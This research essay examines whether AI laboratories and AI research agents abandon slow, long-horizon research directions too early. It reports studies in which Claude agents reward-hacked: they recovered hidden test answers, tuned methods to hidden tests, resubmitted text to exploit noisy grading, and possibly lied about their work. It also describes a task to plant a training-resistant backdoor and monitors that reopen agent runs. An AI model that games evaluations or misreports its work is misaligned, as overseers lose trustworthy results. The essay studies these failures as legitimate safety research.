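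The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* summarizes a podcast interview in which Tworek gave several reasons. He cited fierce competition for the best model, the need to justify the cost of chips, rigid divisions between teams, and salaries so high that researchers chase short-term wins to avoid risking their jobs. Extra compute would do little about the team divisions or the effect of high salaries.

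Later reports add evidence on both sides. *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年，整个AI研究迅速走向自动化*, 许's Chinese-language account of another interview, reports Tworek's explanation of why nobody has replaced the transformer, the design that almost all language models share. He said that new designs were very hard to code, and that even those that worked at small scale needed a team and approval for much more compute, a stage at which many ideas were abandoned. The same account credits OpenAI's reasoning models to years of exploration and to leaders, including Pachocki, who decisively gave the work compute when it mattered. So OpenAI has funded a slow direction when its leaders believed in it.

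Tworek responded by founding Core Automation, which aims to automate its own research. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, the company plans to use small teams and capable agents to develop new learning algorithms and designs that scale better than transformers. Tworek is betting that cheaper coding will revive research directions that were once too expensive to try. Agents can help with the coding, but a promising design will still need a large test, and a new company has far fewer chips than OpenAI.

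None of these accounts attributes the cuts to AI agents. The people who spoke to the Financial Times pointed to competition from Google and Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2025. The case is evidence that a laboratory can give slow research directions too little compute even when it has billions of dollars' worth, but it doesn't show that abundant labor makes this more likely.

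### Too many starts

A laboratory can also lose slow research directions by funding many of them without giving any enough compute to finish, as the complaint about receiving too little to validate an idea suggests.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 units of compute and 100 research directions. The first unit it spends on a direction yields one point of results, the second two, the third three, and so on. In 99 of the directions, the yield stops rising once it reaches 100 points per unit. In the remaining direction it never stops rising, but that direction looks like the others until the laboratory has spent more than 100 units on it.

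| What the laboratory does | Average total result | Share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Puts everything into the best direction, if it knew which | 500,500 | 100% |
| Picks one direction at random and stays with it | 99,105 | 20% |
| Gives every direction ten units | 5,500 | 1% |

Spreading compute evenly is by far the worst choice, because no direction gets past its unproductive early stage. Even a clever search cannot average more than about 27 percent of the best result, since the laboratory has enough compute to push only nine directions past 100 units. With 400 directions that level off at 50 points, the limit falls to about 14 percent. In hard cases like these, quadrupling the number of directions roughly halves what the laboratory can expect to achieve relative to the best possible choice.

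Computer scientists call this the improving bandits problem. It is like the slot machine problem described earlier, except that each machine pays more the longer someone plays it. The usual version assumes diminishing returns, so each play raises the payout by no more than the previous play did. Early results are then very informative. A direction that gained two points from its last unit will gain at most two from the next, and one that has stopped improving will never start again, so the laboratory can safely drop it.

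Slow bets often break this assumption. The colleague's method shows nothing for a year and a half and then, if it works, improves suddenly by a large amount. A lab that used the rule for diminishing returns would see no progress in the first month, conclude there would never be any, and cancel every project like his.

The loss from spreading compute thinly is also larger for such bets. Suppose that only one of the 100 directions works, and that it shows no results until it has received 500 units. The laboratory can take only two directions that far, so it has a 2 percent chance of finding the right one. It has no chance if it gives ten units to each of the 100 directions, or 100 units to each of ten.

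Abundant labor may do the most damage by letting a laboratory spread its compute across too many directions. A laboratory could not start a hundred directions when each needed a researcher willing to spend years on it, but with agents it can start them in an afternoon. If it divides its 10,000 GPU-hours a month equally, each direction gets 100 hours a month when it needs 500, and a test that should take two years takes ten. The laboratory would do better to give twenty directions all the compute they need and leave the other eighty as notes in a file, but somebody has to choose the twenty before any of them has produced a result.

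## Whether evaluation is what forces early abandonment

A laboratory that has picked its twenty directions will have to decide repeatedly whether each still deserves its compute. The experts who decide must check that results are right and judge whether a direction with no results yet deserves more time. If the colleague's code fails in month five, a reviewer does the first job when she finds the faulty line and the second when she decides whether five months of faulty code count against his method.

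Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, similarly distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria. They count dividing resources among research directions as a fuzzy task on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Most nineteenth-century physicists, for example, accepted without good evidence that light travels through a medium called the aether. They changed their minds only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

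Physicists recovered from that error because they kept testing. A laboratory that wrongly continues a slow direction will also discover its mistake eventually, as failures accumulate. But if it wrongly abandons one, nobody runs the experiment that would have revealed the mistake.

Slow bets are especially hard to judge because they have no intermediate measure of success. For a year and a half, the colleague's method would produce much the same broken code and lost comparisons whether it was sound or hopeless. A reviewer who read all of it might understand the code well and still have almost no basis for deciding whether to continue.

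### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose a laboratory has 200 slow research directions, and experts spend four hours a month reviewing each one. That takes 800 hours a month, or about five full-time reviewers. Doing the four-hour reviews once a quarter instead would take about 267 hours a month, or about 1.7 full-time reviewers.

The quarterly figure is probably too low, because the reviewer has three months of work to catch up on. Some parts of a review, such as recalling what the direction is for and weighing its prospects, take the same time however long it has been since the last review. The rest takes longer when there is more new work to read.

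| Schedule for 200 directions | Hours per review | Expert hours a month | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 4 | 800 | 5 |
| Quarterly, with no catching up | 4 | 267 | 1.7 |
| Quarterly, with 1 hour of reading per month of work and 3 hours of weighing | 6 | 400 | 2.5 |
| Quarterly, with 3 hours of reading per month of work and 1 hour of weighing | 10 | 667 | 4.2 |

Reviewing less often therefore saves little time if most of that time goes into reading. A laboratory gets closer to the last row as its agents produce more output.

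Less frequent reviews also let hopeless directions run longer. If a direction becomes hopeless at a random moment and the next review reveals it, the laboratory pays on average for half a month of useless work under monthly reviews and a month and a half under quarterly ones. The extra month costs about $88,000 for the compute-heavy bet with cheap labor and $13,000 for the theory bet, so reviewers should review compute-heavy directions more often.

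On the other hand, every review is a chance to cancel a good direction by mistake. If a reviewer does that 3 percent of the time, independently at each review, 48 percent of good directions survive two years of monthly reviews, while 78 percent survive two years of quarterly ones. A reviewer has little chance of spotting real failure in a silent bet but can still cancel a good one by mistake, so silent bets need fewer reviews, even though each review is harder.

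Whether a laboratory runs out of reviewers or chips first depends on the work. The laboratory with 10,000 GPU-hours a month runs out of chips first, because it could run only twenty slow directions, and reviewing those every month would take half of one person's time. Theory directions need no experiments, so reviewers are likely to be the limit there. At four hours a month per direction, two people can review 80. If agents are working on 200, the laboratory has to drop 120, shorten the reviews or leave some of the work unread.

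Code review is already a constraint in programming. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) warned that human review would become the bottleneck if people could not read code as fast as Claude wrote it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that review had already become the bottleneck inside the company. Anthropic now has Claude review proposed changes too, and the company estimates that doing so earlier would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

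That helps with checking results, but Anthropic says people are still better at deciding which results to trust and when an approach has reached a dead end.

### Judging work that has no results

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how much AI safety researchers agree about proposals that nobody has carried out. They had Claude write 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test does not cover. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with about six minutes for each.

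When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, other researchers agreed 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. After the researchers discussed their scores in pairs and revised them, agreement was 49 percent across all 353 comparisons. It was 68 percent for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence, but there were only 65 of these.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17 percent of cases, someone had misread the proposal, a mistake that more time would fix. In 23 percent, the researchers had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work. More reading can't settle those differences, and often only doing the research can. In another 21 percent, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

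The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with 77 percent of those preferences. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60 percent, and nearly all the other models did no better than chance.

If experts disagree this often about which work looks promising, whether a slow direction continues may depend on who reviews it. Even when experts agree, they can be wrong. The proposals were modeled on four-month projects, though, and a reviewer of a direction already under way has more to go on than a few paragraphs.

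### A problem with a score

Agents can do well when somebody has already solved the evaluation problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the open alignment question of how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The question stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would if trained on the correct answers.

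Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents then worked in parallel from different, deliberately vague starting points, sharing findings and code. They reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 combined hours of work and cost about $18,000. A second team of nine agents without separate starting points converged on similar ideas and made less progress.

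The agents had found their methods using a set of chat preferences. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, the gain was within the noise. The researchers suspect they adapted the idea poorly, but they also say agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they are given.

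The agents cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some recovered hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching how the score changed.

The agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail and that a panel of experts might have refused to fund. They could try these directions because each training run took less than two hours, so they soon found out whether an idea was helping. The colleague has to wait almost two years to find that out.

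### Where the freed hours go

Wen and colleagues give a reason to think that such agents will help long-horizon research anyway. They argue that alignment has more promising directions than researchers, so every hour someone spends on a well-specified problem takes an hour away from "vaguer, riskier bets". If agents take over the well-specified problems, people can work on those bets.

That works only if supervising agents doesn't use up the time saved. Suppose a problem used to take a researcher 50 hours, and now she spends 10 hours setting up the score, closing loopholes and checking what the agents found. She saves 40 hours, but delegating four more problems of the same kind would use them all. In general, if a problem takes D hours to do and E hours to delegate, she loses time once she delegates more than D/E problems for each one she used to do herself.

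The study offers some evidence on both sides. The researchers understood and verified the agents' methods in far less time than inventing them would have taken, which suggests that E is small. But they put substantial effort into making the tests hard to cheat on, and the agents kept finding new ways around their patches. The researchers conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing ideas to designing evaluations.

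They did not track how anyone used the hours saved. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention is already the bottleneck at Anthropic, so those hours will probably go into checking more agent work unless managers set them aside for something else.

Time spent on evaluation may still help slow bets, because researchers could use it to design early tests like the one that would have been worth up to $3 million in the colleague's three-year project.

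### Ten failures that people could already measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied the approach to ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (going along with a user's false belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help). For each problem, five Claude agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again.

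Each problem had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

fraction closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which multiplies the n fractions and takes the nth root. Fractions of 90, 90 and 10 percent give 43 percent, while an ordinary average would give 63. An agent therefore can't win by excelling on one benchmark and neglecting another. But the score would be a poor way to judge an unfinished idea, because a method that completely solves two benchmarks and does nothing for the third scores zero, the same as a method that does nothing.

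To guard against misleading scores, the researchers rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They also tested the leading methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reported that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap on the original benchmarks and that the gains largely held up in the further tests.

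Twenty-eight safety researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the problems, with up to eight hours to develop each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores, while the researchers could not improve their ideas after seeing how they scored.

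On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for harm to other abilities. Those ideas may still have had value, because the study judged each by its first implementation. A laboratory that did the same would abandon most research directions that are slow to show results. The agents mostly needed several hours of attempts before they beat the best human idea.

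People had chosen the problems and validated the benchmarks before any agent began, so success was measurable from the start, and an agent could test an idea in half an hour. Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. They think alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

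### Runs that their own researchers misjudged

When a score is a poor measure of a task's purpose, even the person who set the task can misjudge the work. Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organization, described three examples in August 2026. In each, a team of about five Claude agents worked on one task and competed on a leaderboard. A typical run lasted 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred pull requests (submissions that each contain a hypothesis and a result). Reading 200 of them at ten minutes each would take 33 hours, about twice as long as the run.

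The researchers copied an agent's conversation partway through a run and asked the copy what the agent was doing. Another model rated how well the agent's goal and behavior matched what the researcher wanted.

In the first example, the agents had to teach a model invented concepts, each combining features such as a color, an animal and a shape. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But the check-ins showed that one agent had dropped its own work to copy a competitor and that another was tuning its method directly to the hidden test. A third had submitted more than ten near-identical entries so that one might score well by chance.

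The next task was to plant a backdoor (a hidden behavior set off by a trigger) that would survive further training. The agents reached the top score almost immediately, so they invented harder tests and used them to find a method that worked. The organization considers this by far its most successful run, and suspects that the agents did what it wanted because they could no longer raise their score. But the agents' descriptions became so hard to follow that the researchers struggled to verify the work.

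The last task had no clear measure of success. The agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had taken over the AI safety community, and a language model graded the drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had found that the grades were noisy, so they kept resubmitting the same text to try to get a high grade by chance.

The researcher dismissed a repeat of this run entirely, but the check-ins showed some stretches of real research. After a restart, one agent gathered and analyzed data from an online forum. It went back to trying to raise its score after it lost first place on the leaderboard.

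People approved one run that contained hidden cheating and dismissed another that contained real work. Dismissing real work is the mistake that ends slow directions early. Three tasks at one organization can't show how common that mistake is, and agents can lie when asked what they are doing. The blog post's conclusion was also fixed in advance, which may have encouraged the agents to cheat. But these runs lasted less than a day, and at the same rate a two-year direction would produce more than 200,000 pull requests.

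### Machine checks and AI reviewers

Computers can check proofs, which makes mathematical results much easier to verify. But these checks don't show whether a half-finished theory is worth another year of work, since it may contain fifty correct lemmas and still never produce an important result.

AI reviewers cover more fields. The largest trial so far took place at the AAAI-26 conference, which added one AI review to the human reviews of every paper that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 each. In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for finding technical errors, on a scale from −2 to 2.

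They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasize minor issues, and some wrote that the system had trouble telling which issues mattered. Among committee members, 49 percent said the AI review had missed something a human would probably have caught. People chose whether to answer, so they may not be typical. This evidence suggests that AI reviewers could take over part of the checking. If they took over half of each four-hour review, the laboratory with 200 directions would need 2.5 human reviewers instead of five, and those reviewers could spend their time deciding whether to continue each direction.

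The TASTE results suggest that AI systems are weaker at that decision. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested a narrower skill, guessing which of two ideas will do better on benchmarks before anyone runs the experiment. Its system was right 63.6 percent of the time on 35 newly implemented ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) assembled 11,488 labeled pairs of ideas to train small models for the same task. Both studies used benchmarks to determine which idea won, so the results apply more to probes than to long-horizon bets. Chen and colleagues propose training similar forecasters for long experiments, including forecasters that help decide when to stop.

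AI reviewers may already help tell a bad idea from a badly executed one. Wen and colleagues noticed that a search guided only by scores can abandon a whole direction after one failed training run. An agent that reads the logs may find that the training settings caused the failure, fix them and get a good result. This is the kind of help the colleague needs in month five, though the evidence comes from development runs and not from a controlled test.

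Using many AI reviewers may not make up for their individual weaknesses. Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents with shared training make related mistakes, and give the example of ten papers that all suggest a model is safe but rest on one hidden assumption. Agents' reports of dead ends could share a hidden assumption in the same way.

Suppose a theory has a 20 percent chance of being right, and an agent calls it a dead end 90 percent of the time if it is wrong and 30 percent of the time if it is right. One such report lowers the chance to about 8 percent. Three independent reports lower it to about 1 percent, which is below the 1.6 percent threshold for continuing the theory bet when labor is cheap, so the laboratory stops. But if all three agents run on the same model and share its blind spot, the last two reports may add nothing. In that case the chance is still about 8 percent, and the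 laboratory has dropped a theory worth continuing.

### Milestones agreed in advance

Before work starts, the laboratory and the researcher can agree on what result the work should produce, and by when. The researcher might promise that within a year his method will keep a small model from forgetting one earlier task, even if it does worse than the standard method on everything else. At the end of the year, the reviewer can check whether the method did this instead of relying on a vague impression.

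As in the two-stage model described earlier, this works only if good directions tend to reach the milestone sooner than bad ones. The evidence that milestones benefit slow research is largely theoretical, though Chen and colleagues used a related safeguard in half-hour experiments. Their agents had to describe each method in a short paper before seeing any results, and could not change the description afterwards.

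Arcadia Impact's runs suggest that agents may pursue a milestone in ways that undermine its purpose. The laboratory can reduce that risk by hiding the exact test from them, as Chen and colleagues did with one benchmark for each problem.

Milestones also give reviewers fewer chances to cancel good work by mistake. With the same 3 percent error rate, 89 percent of good directions would survive four milestone decisions in two years, compared with 48 percent under monthly reviews. Reviewers could still check the results every month, as long as they decided whether to continue only on the agreed dates.

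## Whether AI research agents stay with slow directions

Between agreed decision dates, the agents decide for themselves which idea to try first, how thoroughly to test it and when to move on. They can drop a good idea after one weak test or spend days polishing a bad one, so being tireless does not guarantee that they would stay with a hard question through months of such decisions.

### Two projects that ended with money left

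Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what agents do with open questions. They took the questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that works with tables receives data unlike the data it started from.

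Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, further credit for GPUs, and web access. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave the personas paper a 2 and the detector paper a 1, both clear rejections.

Both agents dropped their most ambitious targets within ten hours, but not because of engineering problems. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own GPU setups. The researchers found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

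The personas agent planned to explore for about 42 hours and compare three methods. It got a mildly positive result from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The detector agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours. It then decided to write a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, although it had more than 100 hours left.

The agents rejected these ideas after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data, and failing such a test is weak evidence against an idea. Suppose each of six ideas has a 20 percent chance of working, independently of the others, and that a working idea passes a small test 40 percent of the time while a bad one never passes. The chance that at least one of the six works is 74 percent before testing and still 57 percent after all six fail. Viet Nguyen, a co-author of the original detector paper, made the same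 objection to the agent's conclusion, calling it "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

Both agents also began with their boldest idea. An agent that does this and drops each idea after one poor result will lose its bold ideas first. David Africa, who co-wrote the original personas paper, noticed that the agent's hypotheses became narrower and less interesting each time it discarded one.

After giving up good ideas too early, the agents spent too long on weak ones. They regularly sent their drafts to a reviewing agent, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They rarely started again by handing the question to a subagent, a helper with no memory of the failed work.

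Agents can therefore abandon some ideas too early and persist with others too long in the same project. Before the agents had committed to an approach, they dropped an idea after one bad result. Once they had a draft, they treated each bad review as a problem to fix in the text. In both situations they should have asked how likely the direction was to succeed with more work.

The agents still had labor and compute left. The personas agent used just over a third of its $3,000, and the detector agent used about 41 percent. The unspent credit had no other use, so by the stopping rule another experiment cost almost nothing, and any idea with a real chance deserved more work. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection from its reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents have a poor sense of what they can do in an hour, perhaps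 because they learned about deadlines from people, who work much more slowly.

After pilot runs with too little exploration, the researchers told the agents not to start writing for 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough, but the agents still committed early.

As a check, the researchers gave the detector question to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex program. This time, software outside the agent restarted it whenever it stopped with budget left. The agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, so here the budget did force the work to end, with nearly 100 hours unused. It had spent most of the credit trying out hypotheses, and little was left when it found one to test at a larger scale. The experiments were again too small, and the paper again made no new contribution.

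Two questions are too few to show how often agents behave this way. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions by other methods. The agents had to submit a paper and could not just report failure, which may have led the detector agent to make its sweeping negative claim. A software fault also reset the detector agent's session 14 times, and it lost some of what it had learned each time. The personas agent had only five resets, though, and its paper had much the same weaknesses.

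### Ten weeks under one rule

The agents in that study worked for less than a week. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) followed one agent for about ten weeks as it designed an image classifier. The agent used about 2,400 GPU-hours to test roughly 100 hypotheses, one at a time. The classifier had an unusual design, so the agent couldn't just copy a published recipe.

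The agent followed a commit-or-discard rule. It kept one current best version, called the champion. To test each hypothesis, it changed one thing in the champion, trained the altered version and compared its score with the champion's. If the altered version did better, it became the new champion. Otherwise the agent discarded the change and started its next attempt from the old champion.

Suppose the champion classifies 90 percent of images correctly. Change A or change B alone would lower this to 89 percent, but the two together would raise it to 94 percent. The agent tries each change separately, sees the score fall, and undoes it. However long it works, it will never reach 94 percent, because it would first have to keep a version that scores 89.

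Computer scientists call this greedy search, because each step has to bring an immediate gain. A long-horizon bet usually gives worse results before it gives better ones. The colleague's learning method would do worse than the standard method in the first comparison, so an agent following this rule would delete it the same day.

The agent raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. Its first hypothesis, which added a common type of layer missing from the starting design, contributed 79.5 percent of that gain. Later in the first phase, the agent tested 29 hypotheses in a row, and only six helped, by an average of 0.17 points each. It didn't recognize that it had nearly exhausted the kind of change it was making.

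The researchers then gave it access to published papers, let it change more of the code and told it to look for new mechanisms. The share of hypotheses that changed the code, rather than only the settings, rose from 5 to 76 percent. Accuracy rose again, from 95.1 to 96.6 percent. The researchers made all these changes at once, so nobody can tell which one helped.

In the last phase the agent worked on ImageNet, a much larger set of pictures. It tested 18 hypotheses and kept two, which raised accuracy by only 0.26 points. The agent repeatedly wrote in its notes that it needed a fundamentally different kind of design, but then proposed another small variation on the same one.

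Some ideas the agent had discarded became useful later. Mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 0.77 points on a harder dataset with 100 categories. The agent tested it again only after the researchers reminded it to revisit its training settings. A laboratory could record the conditions under which each idea failed, so that agents try it again when those conditions change.

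Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's caution to the rule, since any agent that obeyed it would search greedily. But the rule can't explain why, after a bold hypothesis failed, the agent made only safe proposals for several turns, even when its instructions allowed another bold one. The division between rule and model is the researchers' judgment, based on one uncontrolled run. They did not repeat it under another rule or compare the agent with a person. They also intervened at several points and ended the project themselves.

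Some evidence suggests that agents behave similarly without such a rule. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave agents the code and data behind five recent papers but removed each paper's method. The agents had to invent a method that beat the older ones. An agent running on GPT-5 succeeded in one of 15 attempts.

The researchers list impatience among the common failures. Agents usually kept patching the first approach they got to run. One of the five tasks was continual learning, the colleague's problem. In more than 20 runs, every agent used the same basic recipe under different names. When the researchers gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, the results did not improve.

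Agents also misjudged experiments they had already started. One canceled three training jobs after 52 minutes because their logs were empty. Another kept checking a crashed job for eight hours. It noticed that the log had stopped changing but assumed the output was delayed. These were 2025 models, so newer ones may do better.

### Starting again from the same files

Several remedies that Safdar and Saadeldin suggest would keep more than one line of work going. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure that does this on 13 tasks, including packing shapes, breaking codes and designing a very small image classifier.

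The researchers first ran the same agent several times on each task. On one programming puzzle, eight runs leveled off at scores between 68 and 100, and the weaker ones did not catch up even with much more compute. To find out why, the researchers had a language model judge which submissions took similar approaches, then used its judgments to map the submissions. The map correctly predicted 85 percent of the judgments they had held back, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

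On most of the tasks they mapped, each run stayed largely within one region, which Cai and colleagues call an *idea basin*. On another puzzle, the two best runs shared one basin and all the others were in a second. The agents in the second basin kept improving an approach that was never going to do as well. (On a scheduling task, the basins overlapped so much that the researchers draw no conclusions from them.)

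Fork-and-flush tries to move a run out of its basin:

1. Start four agents with empty folders and give each about 6 percent of the compute budget.
2. Keep the agent with the highest score and let it work alone until a third of the budget is gone.
3. Copy its files to four new agents that have no record of its conversation, and give each about 6 percent of the budget.
4. Keep the one with the highest score and let it work alone until two thirds of the budget is gone.
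5. Copy the files to four new agents once more, then let the winner use what remains.

Copying the work to several agents (the fork) and clearing the conversation (the flush) leaves the new agents with the code and results so far but not the reasoning behind them, so they are less likely to continue in the same direction.

The researchers compared this with spending the same budget on a single long run, and with best of four, which splits the budget equally among four separate runs and keeps the highest score. Here are the average scores on some of the tasks.

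| Task | Single run | Best of four | Fork-and-flush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing shapes into a rectangle | 88.6 | 90.7 | 94.4 |
| Locating a source of groundwater pollution | 64.6 | 76.5 | 85.9 |
| Contest puzzle AHC014 | 23.7 | 20.7 | 57.5 |
| Placing relay stations | 72.59 | 72.74 | 72.81 |
| Code-breaking | 155.3 | 141.1 | 144.6 |
| Average over all 13 tasks, rescaled | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

Fork-and-flush had the best average on 12 of the 13 tasks. The last row rescales each task so that its worst run counts as 0 and its best as 1, so a 0.2-point difference in placing relay stations can count as much as a 34-point difference in the contest puzzle. The overall average is therefore a better measure of how consistently the method won than of how much it won by.

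Both parts of the procedure helped. On the 11 cheaper tasks, the rescaled average was 0.45 for a single run that kept its memory, 0.55 with flushing alone, 0.57 with forking alone and 0.71 with both. The flushing result is especially relevant to long projects because flushing needs no extra agents. The agent starts a new conversation from time to time, with the same files.

When a laboratory pauses a project and later hands its files to a new model, the new model starts without the earlier reasoning. These results suggest that losing that reasoning can help as well as hurt.

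The exception was code-breaking, where the agent had to recover hidden values in 200 puzzles of increasing difficulty. A single run solved 155 on average, and fork-and-flush solved 145. Flushing alone solved 148 and forking alone solved 147, so both clearing the memory and dividing the effort seem to have hurt. With so few runs of each method, part of the difference may be chance.

How each method divides its budget may also explain part of this result. Fork-and-flush runs three rounds of four agents, and each agent uses 6 percent of the budget per round, for a total of 72 percent. It discards three of the four agents each round, which wastes about 54 percent of all the compute. The surviving line of work therefore gets about 46 percent of the budget, compared with 25 percent in best of four and 100 percent in a single run. If a task mainly needs a long effort in one direction, the single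 run has a large advantage.

### What happens to a slow starter

Fork-and-flush might also discard the work a long-horizon bet requires. Suppose one new agent refines the existing approach and gains one point within its 6 percent of the budget. Another starts a different approach that would eventually gain 20 points but needs 15 percent of the budget just to match the old score. The procedure keeps the first agent and discards the second.

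Six percent of a two-year project is about six weeks. At that point the colleague's method would still be performing worse than the standard one, so it would be eliminated in the first round.

Cai and colleagues told two of the four agents in each later round to choose a different approach, adding that results could get worse before they got better. One of these two agents won in 81 of 178 rounds (46 percent), no more often than expected by chance. The agents had been told they could fall behind for a while, but the procedure still kept whichever agent had the highest score at the end of the round.

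A laboratory could protect approaches that start slowly by giving them longer trials. With the same 24 percent of the budget for each round, it could run two agents for 12 percent each instead of four for 6 percent each. An approach that needs 10 percent would then have enough time, but the laboratory would try half as many approaches. It could also exempt one agent from the comparison until an agreed date.

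The researchers had first tried starting a new round only when progress stalled. In 15 of 25 trial runs, the budget ran out before this rule triggered a new round. One reason was that tiny improvements kept counting as progress, even when the agent was stuck near a poor local optimum. A manager who continues any project that shows recent progress would make the same mistake with a weak direction that improves slightly every month.

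Every task in the study also had an automatic score, so the procedure could compare agents at any time with almost no effort. The colleague's method has no useful score for a year and a half, and during that time somebody would have to choose among four half-built versions by judgment.

### Software that reopens a finished run

Another way to prevent early abandonment is to not let the agent decide when to stop. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, did this with an agent improving a wildfire model. On its own, the agent tended to settle on the first explanation that looked defensible and write its report.

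The researchers added a monitoring program that runs outside the agent. When the agent finishes a piece of work, the program sends a summary to a separate language model, which compares the work with requirements the researchers set beforehand and advises whether to accept it. If the work doesn't meet the requirements, the program can send new instructions and reopen the run, even if the agent has already written its final report.

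In one logged case, the program rejected a finished report and made the agent test combinations it had not tried. In another, the agent tried to stop with a result too close to the starting model to count as an improvement, and the program made it continue. Adding a paragraph to the agent's original instructions had made it combine ideas sooner, but it still stopped after one shallow attempt.

These two cases show that an outside program can keep an agent working. It is less clear whether the extra work is worth its cost. In the first case, the agent still ended with the model it had started from. Srinivasan and Paragiri do not report an average effect over many runs. In the check by Kirgis and colleagues, a similar outside program helped GPT-5.6 Sol spend all of its credit without producing a good paper.

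The judge also intervened when a bad candidate had the higher score. One version of the wildfire model scored 0.6774 overall and another 0.6767, a difference too small to matter. But the higher-scoring version had become much worse at predicting fires in northern forests, where its score fell by 0.086, while the other's fell by only 0.004. The judge rejected the higher-scoring version, which fork-and-flush would have kept.

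### Agents that must commit to a plan

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested a more direct way to make agents persist. They used Station, a simulated research community in which six agents run experiments, publish papers for one another and choose their own directions. A run lasts 300 rounds.

After a short warm-up, each agent must submit a research proposal to another agent, the Supervisor. The proposal describes a direction and commits the agent to it for a fixed number of rounds. The Supervisor cannot run experiments. It checks that the agents keep to their proposals and allows a change of direction only in exceptional cases, such as when essential software is missing.

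Every 50 rounds, the agents also have to stop and answer questions about whether a researcher in the field would find their work new and important, and whether they are about to give up too soon. GPT-5.5 writes all these answers, even for agents that normally run on another model.

To measure the effect, Du and Chung gave agents the main questions from three papers that had been selected for talks at a leading AI conference. The agents had no access to the findings or the web, and Du and Chung counted how many of the findings they rediscovered. Station rediscovered 62.7 percent on average. Two other research systems rediscovered between 14 and 21 percent with the same total experiment time.

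Station keeps most of this advantage when its agents are not forced to persist with a direction. One task was based on a paper about whether a program trained to solve a box-pushing puzzle plans its moves ahead. Station found 75.8 percent of the paper's results with the Supervisor and the regular reflections, and 57.9 percent without them, when its agents could change direction freely. The other systems found at most 19.2 percent. The Supervisor and reflections therefore added about 18 percentage points, or two of the paper's 11 findings. Some of Station's lead may come from having several agents, running on different models, choose directions independently.

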